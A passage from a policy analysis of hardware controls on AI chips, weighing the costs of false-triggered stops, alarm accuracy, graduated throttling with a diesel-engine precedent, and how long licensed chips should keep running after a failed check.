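These figures will soon be out of date. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. However, a company training a leading model would probably use newer, more expensive chips. Nvidia's B200 rented for $3.68 an hour in April, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At that price, the company's costs would be about a third higher.

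For the hospital, rent is probably the smallest part of the loss. If its service handles 1,000 scans a day and staff need ten more minutes per scan without it, the extra work comes to 167 hours a day, which costs $25,000 at $150 an hour, about six times the rent. These inputs are guesses, and they leave out the most important risk, that a radiologist reaches an urgent scan too late. A week's stop could exhaust the staff and create a long queue, though an hour's stop at night might harm nobody. Checkpoints, saved states from which a computation can resume, would hardly help, because each scan is a short job that the hospital can rerun from the original image.

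The university has the most to gain from checkpoints. If it saves one every six hours, an unexpected stop will destroy three hours of work on average, worth about $8,200, instead of everything since the start. Checkpoints don't keep the simulation running during the stop, so a week's stoppage costs $460,000 in idle chips however often the university saves its work. The stoppage could cost more if the university has booked a shared machine for a fixed month and another team is due to use it next.

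A company that can recover as quickly as Meta would lose about $2,300 to $3,700 from a brief interruption, including the work it has to repeat. Less experienced operators would lose more. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, cites a case in which just reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Meta, using its own software, needed 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. Saving more often would reduce the work to be repeated, but a large model's checkpoints can take longer to write than a single training step, and copying them out of the chips' memory disrupts the computation.

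An operator might limit its losses by renting other chips. Big cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 per GPU-hour in September, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology firm that compared their published prices. At those rates, the hospital could replace its 64 chips for about $10,600 to $21,900 a day, if privacy rules let it move the scans and the replacement chips still work. The company would find 10,000 chips much harder to replace. SemiAnalysis listed H100s rented without a fixed-term contract as sold out from February to April 2026. The surplus in November would have made replacements easier to find, but a fault that stopped every H100 would stop those chips too.

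Isolated false triggers deserve less attention than shared ones because their expected cost is much lower. At a rate of one in a million per chip-day, isolated triggers would cost the company, which pays $240 million a year in rent, about $11,000 a year if each were as brief as an ordinary interruption. If a faulty update or an issuer's error stopped the whole cluster for a week once every ten years, the cost would average $460,000 a year, about forty times as much. The ten-year interval is only a guess, but the two costs would be equal only if such stoppages happened about once every 400 years.

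### Why most alarms could be wrong

A limit that acts on suspicion can also produce mostly false alarms, even when it works as designed. Suppose an issuer monitors 1,000 clusters, two of which are breaking a rule. Its test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent operators. On average, it will flag 1.8 violators and about ten innocent operators, so only about 15% of its alarms will be right. Even a fairly accurate test gives this result when innocent operators far outnumber violators.

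Repeating the test could make this worse. If the issuer ran it weekly and its errors were independent from week to week, it would flag 41% of the innocent operators at least once a year. But the errors are probably not independent, because a climate simulation that resembles AI training this week will probably resemble it next week. The same ten operators might therefore receive alarms repeatedly. They would need a lasting correction to the test, because restarting their chips would only lead to another alarm.

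The 15% depends heavily on how common violations are. If 100 of the 1,000 clusters were breaking the rule, 91% of the alarms would be correct. An issuer can therefore trust an alarm more when it comes from a region where investigators have already found smuggling, but an honest operator there will find it harder to convince anyone that it is innocent.

Weak alarms can still help inspectors. If they visited only flagged clusters, they would find a violator in about one of every six or seven visits, compared with one in 500 if they chose clusters at random. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends using location checks this way, to generate leads that inspectors then follow up in person.

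### Requiring two sensors to agree

Extra sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a limit has three independent sensors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and acts only if at least two agree. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, so the combined false-alarm rate is about 0.03%.

Voting lowers the share of violations missed only if each sensor misses fewer than half of them, and above that point it raises the share. This is because the combined system misses a violation when at least two sensors miss it. If each sensor misses 10% of violations, the system misses 2.8%. If each misses 50%, the system also misses 50%, and if each misses 60%, it misses 65%. With sensors that miss 10%, 87% of the alarms in the example of 1,000 clusters would be right.

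These gains depend on the sensors failing independently. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared firmware bug that set off all three, the system's false-alarm rate would be about 0.12%, four times as high, and only 61% of alarms would be genuine. If all the false alarms came from the bug, the rate would return to 1% and the extra sensors would not help. Salpekar and colleagues describe a shared firmware bug in Meta's AI clusters that caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. Sensors from different makers, with separately written code, would be safer than three copies of one design, but an overheated room could still affect them all.

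Chemical plants and refineries face the same trade-off. Their safety systems close valves or stop pumps when sensors detect a dangerous pressure or temperature, and engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. To prevent spurious trips, engineers often use two-out-of-three voting, which triggers a shutdown only when at least two of three sensors detect danger. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, designers should also specify the highest spurious-trip rate they will accept for each safety function. A regulator could ask chip designers to specify a maximum rate of false triggers in the same way.

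A refinery's owner, however, suffers from both an explosion and a needless shutdown, so it has good reason to balance the two risks. An issuer that controls chips would bear little of the loss from a wrongful stop unless the law made it pay. Officials would probably face more blame for a missed violation than for a wrongful stop, so they might set the sensors to react too easily.

### When is a stop worth the risk?

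Suppose that, after considering the evidence, an issuer believes an operator is breaking the rule with probability p. Let C be the cost of stopping an innocent operator and H the harm from leaving a violator running. Stopping the chips has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, while leaving them on has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C/(C + H).

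This standard result assumes that a stop prevents all the harm and that stopping a real violator costs nothing. If C and H are equal, the issuer should act only when a violation is more likely than not. If H is 99 times C, a probability above 1% is enough. An alarm that is right 15% of the time justifies a stop only if H is more than about five and a half times C. A day's stop at the company makes C about $660,000 in idle chips alone, so H would have to exceed $3.6 million.

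The rule protects the hospital much more if the aim is to prevent dangerous training runs. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 64 of them would need almost five years at full rated speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, one of the thresholds in Al Ramiah and colleagues' scheme. Ignoring an alarm there for a few days would therefore do little harm, while a wrongful stop could lead to a patient's death. C/(C + H) is then close to one, so the issuer should be almost certain before it acts.

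People who agree on this arithmetic can still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about H. Suppose two officials are considering a day's stop at the company. One sees the rule mainly as protection for a commercial lead and puts H at $1 million. This official should require a probability of at least 40%, and so should ignore the 15% alarm but act on the 87% alarm from three good sensors. The other believes an illegal training run could help someone start a pandemic and puts H at $100 billion, which lowers the threshold to below 0.001%.

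Strangely, the second official's position implies stopping every cluster, including those that pass the test. Two clusters in 1,000 are breaking the rule, so any cluster has a 0.2% chance of being a violator before it is tested. That chance falls to 0.02% if the cluster passes the single test and to about 0.006% if it passes the test with three sensors, but all of these are above the threshold. Stopping every cluster amounts to a general pause on large training runs and makes the accuracy of the sensors almost irrelevant. The officials' disagreement would also affect how long each let a chip run after a failed check, and how quickly each would restart it on appeal.

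Estimates of H are mostly guesses about events that have never happened, and better sensors won't resolve them. C is easier to change. If a milder restriction cost the company a tenth as much as a full stop, the first official's threshold would fall from 40% to about 6%, and the 15% alarm would be enough for that official to act. Both officials could then support the same response, provided the milder restriction still prevented the harm.

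## Can a chip be slowed instead of shut off?

One milder option is graduated throttling, which slows a chip in steps before stopping it or instead of stopping it. No regulator is known to have tried this on AI chips. The evidence is one simulation study from Princeton University, some arithmetic, and the US experience of slowing diesel trucks when their emission controls appear to fail.

### The Princeton simulation

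In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for a way to slow AI work without disabling the chip for everything else. They simulated Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, one clock cycle at a time.

They chose to restrict memory rather than arithmetic. A chip's arithmetic units work much faster than its main memory can supply data, so the chip keeps the data it will soon need in smaller, faster stores. The L2 cache is one such store and serves the whole chip. Shared memory is another, and despite its name it belongs to a single core, one of the chip's many processing units. The study settled on four restrictions:

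- closing part of the cache to new data, until only one eighth is in use;
- holding back each request to the cache, up to eight times the normal delay;
- limiting how often the cache can reply;
- limiting how many sections of a core's shared memory can work at once, from 32 down to four.

Other processors already have similar circuits. Each restriction needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors.

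How much a restriction slows a language model depends on which phase the model is in. In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. It multiplies large matrices and uses the same data many times, so prefill slows down when the cache is too small to hold that data. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step needs little arithmetic but a lot of data from memory. A longer memory delay therefore slows decode badly, because the chip has little else to do while it waits. In prefill, the chip can usually do other calculations during the wait.

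| Restriction at its strictest | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| One eighth of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Cache replies at one eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| One eighth of the shared-memory sections | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. These figures come from one typical matrix multiplication for each phase, but the pattern was similar when Ma and Forzani added up the main operations of three complete models.

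An issuer that wanted to slow a whole AI service would need at least two of these restrictions, one for each phase. The boundary between the phases also shifts with demand, because a busy service produces answers for many users at once, which makes the matrices larger. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024 rows, the multiplication starts to behave like prefill, and the longer delay loses its effect.

If restrictions are applied in steps, each step also needs to make the chip slower than the last, which can be difficult. Ma and Forzani rejected another way of shrinking the cache because the chip's speed didn't fall steadily as they cut more of it. The cut changed where the chip stored its data, and at some cache sizes too much data had to share the same places.

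Shrinking the cache took the longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 cycles. The paper gives this as 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz it is about 57 microseconds, nearly a thousand times shorter. Either time is tiny compared with the days that a review might take. The study timed only the slowing, but each setting switches in a single cycle, so a wrongly slowed chip should recover about as fast once someone lifts the restriction.

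### Would throttling spare innocent work?

If these restrictions slowed only language models, they would do little harm to a laboratory that an issuer wrongly suspected of running one. Ma and Forzani tested this on six sample programs that Nvidia publishes for programmers, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory restriction also spared most of them, but not one called FDTD3d. When the simulation switched off some of the chip's cores instead, it slowed nearly every program as well as the language model.

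This is only mildly encouraging for the university with the climate simulation. The six programs are small samples, run on their default settings in a simulator. Losing seven eighths of the cache may not affect a program with little data, but it might affect a full climate model. FDTD3d, the exception, repeatedly updates each point of a three-dimensional grid using the points around it, and many climate models do something similar.

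Scientific AI would probably get even less protection. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time, according to Ma and Forzani, and is also central to many models that predict protein structures or read medical scans. The restrictions act on patterns of memory use, which can be the same whatever the calculation is for. A company training a permitted language model would get no protection.

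The study also leaves unclear how well the restrictions would work against illegal training, because it simulated only the running of finished models. Training uses large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow it, but this needs testing.

Selectivity matters because slowing a chip doesn't automatically reduce the evidence an issuer needs before acting. In the earlier formula, p was the probability of a violation, C the cost of a wrongful stop and H the harm from a violator left running. Suppose that slowing the chips costs an innocent operator a fraction a of C, and prevents a fraction b of H. Slowing them is better than doing nothing when

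p > aC/(aC + bH).

If slowing the chips reduces an innocent operator's loss and the harm prevented by the same proportion, the evidence threshold is the same as for a full stop. For example, a throttle that cut everyone's speed by 80% might cause an innocent operator 80% of the loss that a stop would, and prevent 80% of the harm. An issuer with too little evidence to stop the chips would then also have too little evidence to slow them.

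Suppose a selective throttle caused the university 10% of the losses that a stop would, but still prevented 80% of the harm from an illegal training run. If C and H were equal, the threshold would fall from 50% to about 11%, so an alarm that is right only 15% of the time would justify slowing the chips. The 10% is a guess, and the best way to improve it would be a larger test on real scientific software. Even an unselective throttle has some advantage over a stop, because it avoids losses from the interruption itself, such as unsaved work.

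### A ladder with four steps

An issuer could combine throttling with other measures, so that chips first give a warning, then slow down, then refuse new jobs, and finally save a checkpoint and stop. This sequence is hypothetical, but the warning resembles part of a plan by the researchers Egan and Heim, which Ansari describes. Under that plan, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A company whose meter had wrongly counted repeated work could challenge the total before it reached the compute cap.

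The same steps would affect the three operators very differently.

| Step | Hospital reading scans | University running a simulation | Company training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Time to arrange a backup | Time to save a checkpoint | Time to check the meter |
| Reduced speed | Urgent results may come too late | Results come late | Model is finished late |
| No new jobs | The service stops, because each scan is a new job | The current simulation can finish | The current training run can finish |
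| Checkpoint and stop | The service stops | Results so far are safe | Progress so far is safe |

Suppose the hospital's service normally reads a scan in three minutes and would take fifteen at one fifth of the speed. If staff need only ten minutes longer than normal to read a scan without the service, they would do better not to use it. A routine scan could wait, but the slowed service might be useless for a patient with a suspected stroke. The hospital would therefore gain more from a long warning period than from a mild slowdown. If the rule concerns large training runs, a long warning would also carry little risk with only 64 chips.

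The university gains more from being slowed, because its simulation keeps running and loses no unsaved work. But a deeper throttle saves less money. A week at half speed would cost $230,000 in lost chip time, half as much as a week's stop, while a week at one fifth speed would cost about $370,000.

Slowing a single chip could be worse for the company than stopping it. A well-prepared operator can replace a stopped chip within minutes, but one chip running at a fifth of its normal speed could slow thousands of others until an engineer finds the cause. A throttled chip should therefore record the restriction in its fault log, and the operator should be free to replace it with a licensed spare.

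### The slowed violator

Slowing chips still lets a violator keep working. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 12 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. At a fifth of that speed, they would take 58 days. During a week's investigation, a slowed violator would complete 12% of the run, compared with 60% at full speed. If the run was already 90% complete when the alarm came, the slowed chips could finish it within the week. The violator might also make up the lost speed by adding chips that the issuer hadn't restricted.

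Ma and Forzani argue that slowing the chips gives time for an investigation, or forces the operator to use a weaker model if it wants the same speed. An issuer could limit how much work the chips do at reduced speed as well as how long they run. For example, it could let them perform 2% of the FLOP allowed under the cap and then make them save a checkpoint and stop. At one fifth of full speed, that would give the 10,000 chips a little over a day. The run that was 90% complete would stop well short of the end, while an innocent operator would have time to object and would keep its results.

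Slowing a chip works for large training runs because they need so much computation, but it works badly when a small amount of computation is enough to cause harm. If someone asks a finished model for help with a weapon, slowing decode by 80% means a ten-second answer takes fifty seconds. To prevent such answers, an issuer would need to use a different safeguard or shut the chip off.

### What happened with diesel engines

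The closest regulatory precedent is a rule that makes diesel engines lose power. Since 2010, nearly all new diesel trucks in the United States have used a system that injects diesel exhaust fluid to remove nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Because some drivers might prefer not to keep buying the fluid, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had manufacturers program their engines to lose power when sensors detect an empty tank or certain other faults. Originally, a truck slowed to 5 mph within four hours, according to the EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025).

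The sensors also produced false triggers. The EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Sensor Guidance Letter* (2026) acknowledges that a failed sensor can cut an engine's power even when the tank has enough fluid and emissions are normal. In 2021, one sensor error caused failures across all vehicle and engine brands and led to an industry-wide recall. Farmers complained of lost harvests. Overdrive's *How truck and engine OEs might approach EPA's new DEF-derate guidance* quotes the president of a truckers' association on drivers parking their trucks "simply because of a false alarm".

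The EPA has since made the power loss much more gradual, and now proposes to abolish it for new engines.

| Schedule for heavy trucks | Early steps after a fault | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | Rapid loss of speed | 5 mph within 4 hours |
| Guidance of August 2025, for existing trucks | 15% less torque after 10 hours, 30% less after 80 hours | 25 mph after 160 hours |
| Rule for trucks from model year 2027, if they average at least 25 mph | 65 mph at once, 60 after 6 hours, 55 after 12, 50 after 20, 45 after 86, 40 after 119, 35 after 144 | 25 mph after 164 hours |
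| Proposal of July 2026, for new trucks | Visible or audible warnings | No loss of power |

The model-year 2027 rule, which the EPA adopted before the current proposal, is the most detailed of these. Under *Inducements related to SCR* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the truck's maximum speed falls by 1 mph every five minutes until it reaches the next step, which gives the driver time to react. The engine must restore full speed once it confirms that the fault is fixed. The owner can also clear the fault with an ordinary diagnostic tool while the truck is parked. But if the same fault returns within 40 hours of engine operation, the countdown resumes where it left off.

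A chip regulator might want a similar provision, because otherwise a violator could clear each alarm and start again at the first stage. But it would hurt an innocent operator with an intermittent sensor fault, or with a simulation that a classifier repeatedly mistakes for AI training, because each new alarm would bring a shutdown closer. A review that finds an alarm false should therefore reset the countdown to a shutdown.

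The EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2025) also exempts some machines from an early power reduction. Off-road engines, such as those in tractors, lose 25% of their torque after 36 hours, but generators and constant-speed engines such as farm pumps skip this step because the agency says any loss of torque might stop them from doing their job. Their first reduction comes at the final step, at 100 hours, when manufacturers may choose between a 50% loss of torque and a harsher limit, and the guidance also permits short returns to full power. The hospital's service is more like a pump than a truck, so a chip regulator could let it skip the reduced-speed step too.

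Changing engines already in use has been slow. The EPA explains in *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* that the law does not allow it to order such changes, so its guidance is voluntary. In July 2026, eleven months after the guidance appeared, the engine maker Cummins was still rolling out software that gives drivers more time, Truck News reported in *Cummins updates DEF calibrations to reduce unnecessary truck downtime* (2026). Chips could have the same problem if a manufacturer built the schedule into the circuit or if nobody had the power to order a firmware update.

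In March 2026, the EPA also told manufacturers that they could replace the sensors that check the fluid's quality with sensors that measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The new sensors measure more directly what the rule is meant to limit, and the EPA expects far fewer false failures. It cites a Small Business Administration estimate that operators will save $13.79 billion a year, although the agency has an obvious interest in a large figure. For chips, more accurate meters and classifiers could likewise help innocent operators more than a milder response to inaccurate ones.

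The July 2026 proposal goes further by replacing power loss with warnings in new engines (EPA, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties*, 2026). Trucking companies largely welcomed it, according to Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception*, but environmental groups and fuel sellers objected. In *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), NRDC and seven other environmental groups argue that the change would leave "no real backstop" against drivers who stop using diesel exhaust fluid. Energy Marketers of America (2026), whose members sell fuel and in many cases the fluid too, wants to keep a modest, graduated loss of power. It says the EPA has not shown that warnings would work as well.

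The California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's air-pollution regulator, makes the most detailed case against the proposal. A truck that uses water in place of the fluid can emit about 100 times as much nitrogen oxide, so even a few violators matter. The board estimates that the extra pollution under the proposal would cause about 1,500 premature deaths in California between 2027 and 2050. This estimate assumes that the share of trucks with disabled systems would rise from 2% to 4.4%, which nobody can check until the rule changes. The board also argues that the EPA relied on anecdotes and should have surveyed trucking companies to find out how common wrongful power loss is.

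That criticism seems fair. The EPA did not demand failure data from the 14 largest manufacturers until February 2026, about 15 years after the engines went on sale, and the board complains that the agency has not published the results. The two sides are therefore arguing about the trade-off between false triggers and cheating without good figures for either. Clark reported in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) that on 16 November the industry was still waiting for the final rule. A chip regulator could avoid some of this argument by requiring, from the first day, a record of every throttled chip, with the cause and the result of any review.

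The diesel schedule would be a poor one to copy for chips. A trucker can usually end the slowdown by buying fluid or replacing a part, but a chip operator can't fix an error in the issuer's database. And a truck that pollutes for another 160 hours adds only a little to the smog, while chips running at full speed for that long could finish an illegal training run.

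## How long should a chip keep running after a check fails?

A grace period is the amount of time or work a chip is still allowed after a check fails or a licence lapses. No regulator is known to have set one for AI chips. The evidence consists of published licensing designs, arithmetic, and the rules software companies apply when a customer's licence runs out.

### Nvidia's grace periods

Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips, but some of its software already slows a customer's GPU when a licence is missing. The software, vGPU, divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which borrows a licence from a server when it starts. Nvidia's *Licensing* describes two grace periods for the version used for AI. A machine that starts without a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, and then its computing speed drops to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but has lost contact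 with the server runs at full speed for seven days before it slows down. Customers who run their own licence server can change the length of the seven-day period. Full speed returns as soon as the machine gets a licence.

The graphics versions allow less time without the server. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, a licence lasts one day by default, and customers can set any period from ten minutes to seven days. If a machine never gets a licence, after 20 minutes its display falls to 15 frames per second and its calculations slow down. After 24 hours the display falls to three frames per second, and CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI programs run, stops working. Nvidia's newer documentation still describes both stages.

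For AI work, a machine that has recently held a licence gets about 500 times as long as one that hasn't. This is sensible because the first machine is probably still entitled to a licence. The longer period is little help after a storm that cuts both the power and the network, because every machine restarts without a licence and has only 20 minutes. Nvidia lets customers prepare for this with a licence server inside the data centre, up to eight backup servers, and licence files stored on machines that have no network. It also offers email alerts when a renewal fails, but customers have to set them up.

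An issuer of chip licences could adopt the alerts without weakening the limit. The local server is harder to adopt, because if it could restart every chip in the building without the issuer's approval, it would amount to a stockpile of licences that a thief could take along with the chips.

A long licence can also cause shortages. Nvidia (2025) warns that if a virtual machine shuts down abruptly, its licence stays checked out for seven days, and there may be none left for other machines. It advises shortening the licence period. A chip issuer that gave each cluster a fixed total of work could have the same problem, because a broken chip would hold its share until the licence expired.

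Other software companies often allow more time. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* gives a default of 21 days, adjustable from seven to 54. AnyLogic's *Leasing licenses* gives a week for ordinary copies of its simulation software and a year for its private cloud products. These companies risk only some lost sales if a customer cheats, so their figures are a poor guide to what a safety regulator could accept.

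### Ways to give an operator time

The simplest way to give operators time after a failed check is to renew licences well before they lapse. If a full licence lasts seven days and the operator renews it whenever three days remain, a compliant operator always has at least three days to deal with a failed renewal. But if the issuer decides to stop a violator, the violator's chips will keep running for three to seven days, or five on average. Restoring the licence to four days every day would still give compliant operators at least three days, and would limit violators to four.

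Small, frequent renewals are therefore better for the issuer and no worse for an honest operator, provided the chip can record that many licences. A chip using the firmware version of offline licensing might not be able to. If it had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, daily renewals would use them up in a little over three months.

Early renewal also conflicts with the proof of use that *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests as a defence against stockpiling. If applied strictly, proof of use would prevent any licence from arriving early. A reasonable compromise would be to let each chip hold one unused licence. The paper suggests choosing the number of licences to limit paperwork while keeping the power to halt chips in an emergency.

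A second method is a reserve allowance, extra work that a chip can do only after its licence has run out. Ideally the reserve would survive a power cut, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its unused allowance when it switches off. That would require memory that keeps its contents without power and that nobody can rewrite from outside. A fresh reserve at every start would be easier to build, but a violator could easily abuse it by saving a checkpoint and restarting whenever the reserve ran low. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart 100,000 GPUs, so with a 20-minute reserve a violator with that many GPUs could still train for about half the time.

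For checks that don't involve a licence, such as location verification, the chip could start a countdown when a check fails, giving the operator time to repair the connection or repeat the measurement. A countdown in days needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, and clocks can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes machines that can't get a licence because their clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them missed a daylight-saving change. A chip that counts its own clock cycles avoids this problem. Its countdown would pause while the chip was off, but the chip couldn't break a compute cap during that time.

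The shortest useful grace period gives the operator just enough time to save a checkpoint. The hospital has no long computation to save, so it instead needs time to finish the current scans and send new ones elsewhere.

### How long is long enough?

If a check fails because the licence issuer has an outage, the chip should probably keep running for a few days. Microsoft's licensing fault lasted about 20 hours and VMware took more than a day to release its patch, so three days would have covered both, although two cases are weak evidence. This is consistent with Petrie's proposal for licences that last several days.

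An isolated site may need much longer. Suppose a research station's only link to the outside is a weekly supply flight. Under the off-switch design, the chips' random numbers would leave on one flight and the licences would arrive on the next, seven days later. If bad weather cancelled that flight, the wait would be 14 days, so the chips need enough licensed work left to last at least 14 days when the request leaves. A power cut during the wait would make the licences on the plane unusable, because they would not match the chips' new random numbers. No grace period in the licence can fix this, so the station would do better to buy batteries. The firmware version suits such a site better, because the issuer can send licences without waiting for a request, and unused ones remain valid after a power cut.

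The grace period should also outlast the first review, or the chips will stop before anyone has looked at the case. If an issuer promises a decision within three working days, and a check fails on the Friday evening before a Monday holiday, the decision may not come until Thursday evening, six days later, and a full appeal would take longer.

These durations can be weighed against the risk. Let p again be the probability of a violation, c the daily cost of stopping an innocent operator, and h the harm a violator does in a day. Let s be the chance that an innocent fault is still unrepaired when the grace period ends. One more day of grace saves (1 − p)sc on average and costs ph, so it is worth allowing as long as

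s > ph/((1 − p)c).

For the company with 10,000 chips, c is about $660,000. If h is $10 million and only 1% of missed renewals involve a violator, the right-hand side is about 15%. The grace period should then be about two days if 85% of innocent faults are over by that point. For an alarm that is right 15% of the time, the right-hand side rises to 2.7. Since s can't exceed one, there should be no grace period in that case.

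The formula assumes that a violator does the same harm every day. But an illegal training run may do little harm until it is finished. In that case, the harm depends on how much of the run the violator can complete during the grace period.

### What a violator could do in the meantime

A grace period gives a violator as much running time as a compliant operator. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second rarely reaches that speed in training, so we assume it averages 40% of it. In a day, 10,000 such chips would perform 10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares a week of such work with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its last column shows how long each cluster could run if the grace period were a fixed 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold, instead of a fixed time.

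| Cluster | FLOP in a day | FLOP in a week | Week's work as a share of 10^25 | Time to use 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 64 chips | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15% | 45 days |
| University, 1,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4% | 2.9 days |
| Company, 10,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 7 hours |
| Large developer, 100,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 240% | 42 minutes |

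With a week's grace, the large developer could complete two illegal runs of 10^25 FLOP and start a third. The company could complete about a quarter of one, which could be enough to finish a run that was already about three-quarters done. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the shares in the table would be ten times smaller, so in a week the large developer could complete 24% of a run and the company 2.4%.

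These figures also apply to ordinary licence periods, since a chip that has just renewed its licence will run to the end of its allowance whatever the issuer later decides. One of Petrie's alternative security blocks, which uses no cryptography, would need a new licence only once a month. In 30 days, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. But Petrie proposes combining several types of block in each chip, and blocks with daily licences would halt the work much sooner.

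Allowing time to save a checkpoint would permit very little extra computing by comparison. In 20 minutes, the company's chips would do 0.05% of a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the company normally saves every six hours, those 20 minutes would spare it three hours of lost work on average, worth about $82,000. But a violator could also save its progress and continue on other chips. Model locking, which Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss as a way to control the release of finished models, might help. The chips would encrypt the model during training, and a separate body would hold the key. An issuer could let any operator save an encrypted checkpoint, and the operator would get the key once a review had cleared it. This needs new secure hardware, however, which the researchers expect to take one to five years.

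### Counting grace in FLOP

A grace period set in days allows the most computation on the largest clusters, which are the ones a compute cap is mainly meant to control. With a fixed allowance of 10^23 FLOP, no cluster could do more than 1% of a threshold run. The hospital would have 45 days, far longer than it is likely to need. An allowance set as a share of the threshold is also easier to keep up to date. Chips keep getting faster, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect thresholds to need revision as better algorithms reduce the computation a capable model requires. Both changes would make a week's grace more dangerous unless someone shortened it.

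However, seven hours is too short to keep the company's chips running through a 20-hour outage at the issuer. The company could stretch the allowance to about 35 hours by running its chips at a fifth of their speed, which is one of the better uses for throttling. A company of that size can also afford a satellite link and staff on call overnight, unlike many universities.

The issuer would also have to know which chips belong to a cluster. A chip can count only its own work, so the issuer would divide the 10^23 FLOP by the number of chips and write each chip's share into its licence. If the company falsely registered its 10,000 chips as 156 clusters the size of the hospital's, each cluster would get the full 10^23 FLOP. The total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be more than six times what a week's grace would have allowed, and enough to finish an illegal run without any valid licence.

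Ownership records and inspections would catch a crude version of this trick, but the boundaries of a cluster are becoming harder to define. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Chips in different buildings, or with different legal owners, could therefore work on the same model. The paper also describes a possible solution in which secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An issuer could then count the computation in each training run, wherever it took place, but these processors don't exist yet.

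Until they do, the safest rule would end the grace period after 10^23 FLOP or seven days, whichever comes first. A violator who registered falsely would then gain no more than an ordinary week's grace. The hospital would lose most of its 45 days, although the issuer could extend the hospital's limit after an inspector had counted the chips.

FLOP are also hard to measure. The firmware version counts clock cycles, because it is only meant to switch chips on or off and cycles are the closest measure of time used. To convert cycles into FLOP, the issuer would have to assume a speed. If it cautiously assumed the full rated speed, the company's seven hours would shrink to less than three.

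### When to allow no grace

If the owner has reported a chip stolen and the serial number matches, there is no compliant operator to protect, so the chip should get no grace period. Offline licensing can't stop the chip instantly, but a thief normally has to unplug it to carry it away, which wipes its remaining allowance. A chip with spare licences in its memory could still keep working for the thief, which is a good reason to allow only one spare.

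An imminent danger also justifies stopping at once, such as good evidence that a training run is about to produce a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the issuer must choose the length of its licences before any emergency happens. If licences last a week, a decision to halt all large clusters could take a week to take full effect. Daily licences would cut the delay to about a day, but would leave every honest operator less time before its chips stop during an outage.

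Al Ramiah and colleagues give three examples of why an issuer might refuse to renew a licence: a chip has moved to a prohibited country, its user has links to a banned party, or new export controls apply to it. The first two could justify an immediate stop if the issuer has confirmed the facts. When the law changes, the operator may have done nothing wrong, so it seems fair to give it time to finish or move its work.

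Tamper alarms are the most awkward case because a technician who has opened an enclosure for a repair needs time to explain. An attacker could use that time to copy the secrets inside or disconnect the fuses that would disable the chip. One compromise is to wipe the secrets at once but wait to disable the chip permanently until someone has reviewed the alarm. This protects the technician's chip but is less secure against an attacker who wants the chip itself.

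It makes sense to give a chip more time after a missed renewal than after a tamper alarm, because missed renewals will more often have innocent causes. However, a violator can cause a missed renewal by unplugging a cable, so an issuer should never allow more time for one than it would be willing to give a violator.

The size of the cluster seems a better guide to how long the grace period should be than the operator's record. A clean record does lower the probability of a violation, but a patient violator could behave well for years before one illegal run, and a new university laboratory would have no record. The operators with the longest records are also likely to include the largest companies, whose chips can do the most computation in a day.

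An operator's recent use of grace periods is more informative. Without a limit on total grace days, a violator could let location checks fail for six days, pass one on the seventh and start again. An issuer could allow, for example, ten grace days in any year and restore the days used if a review found that the issuer was at fault.

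## Could an emergency key restore a stopped chip at once?

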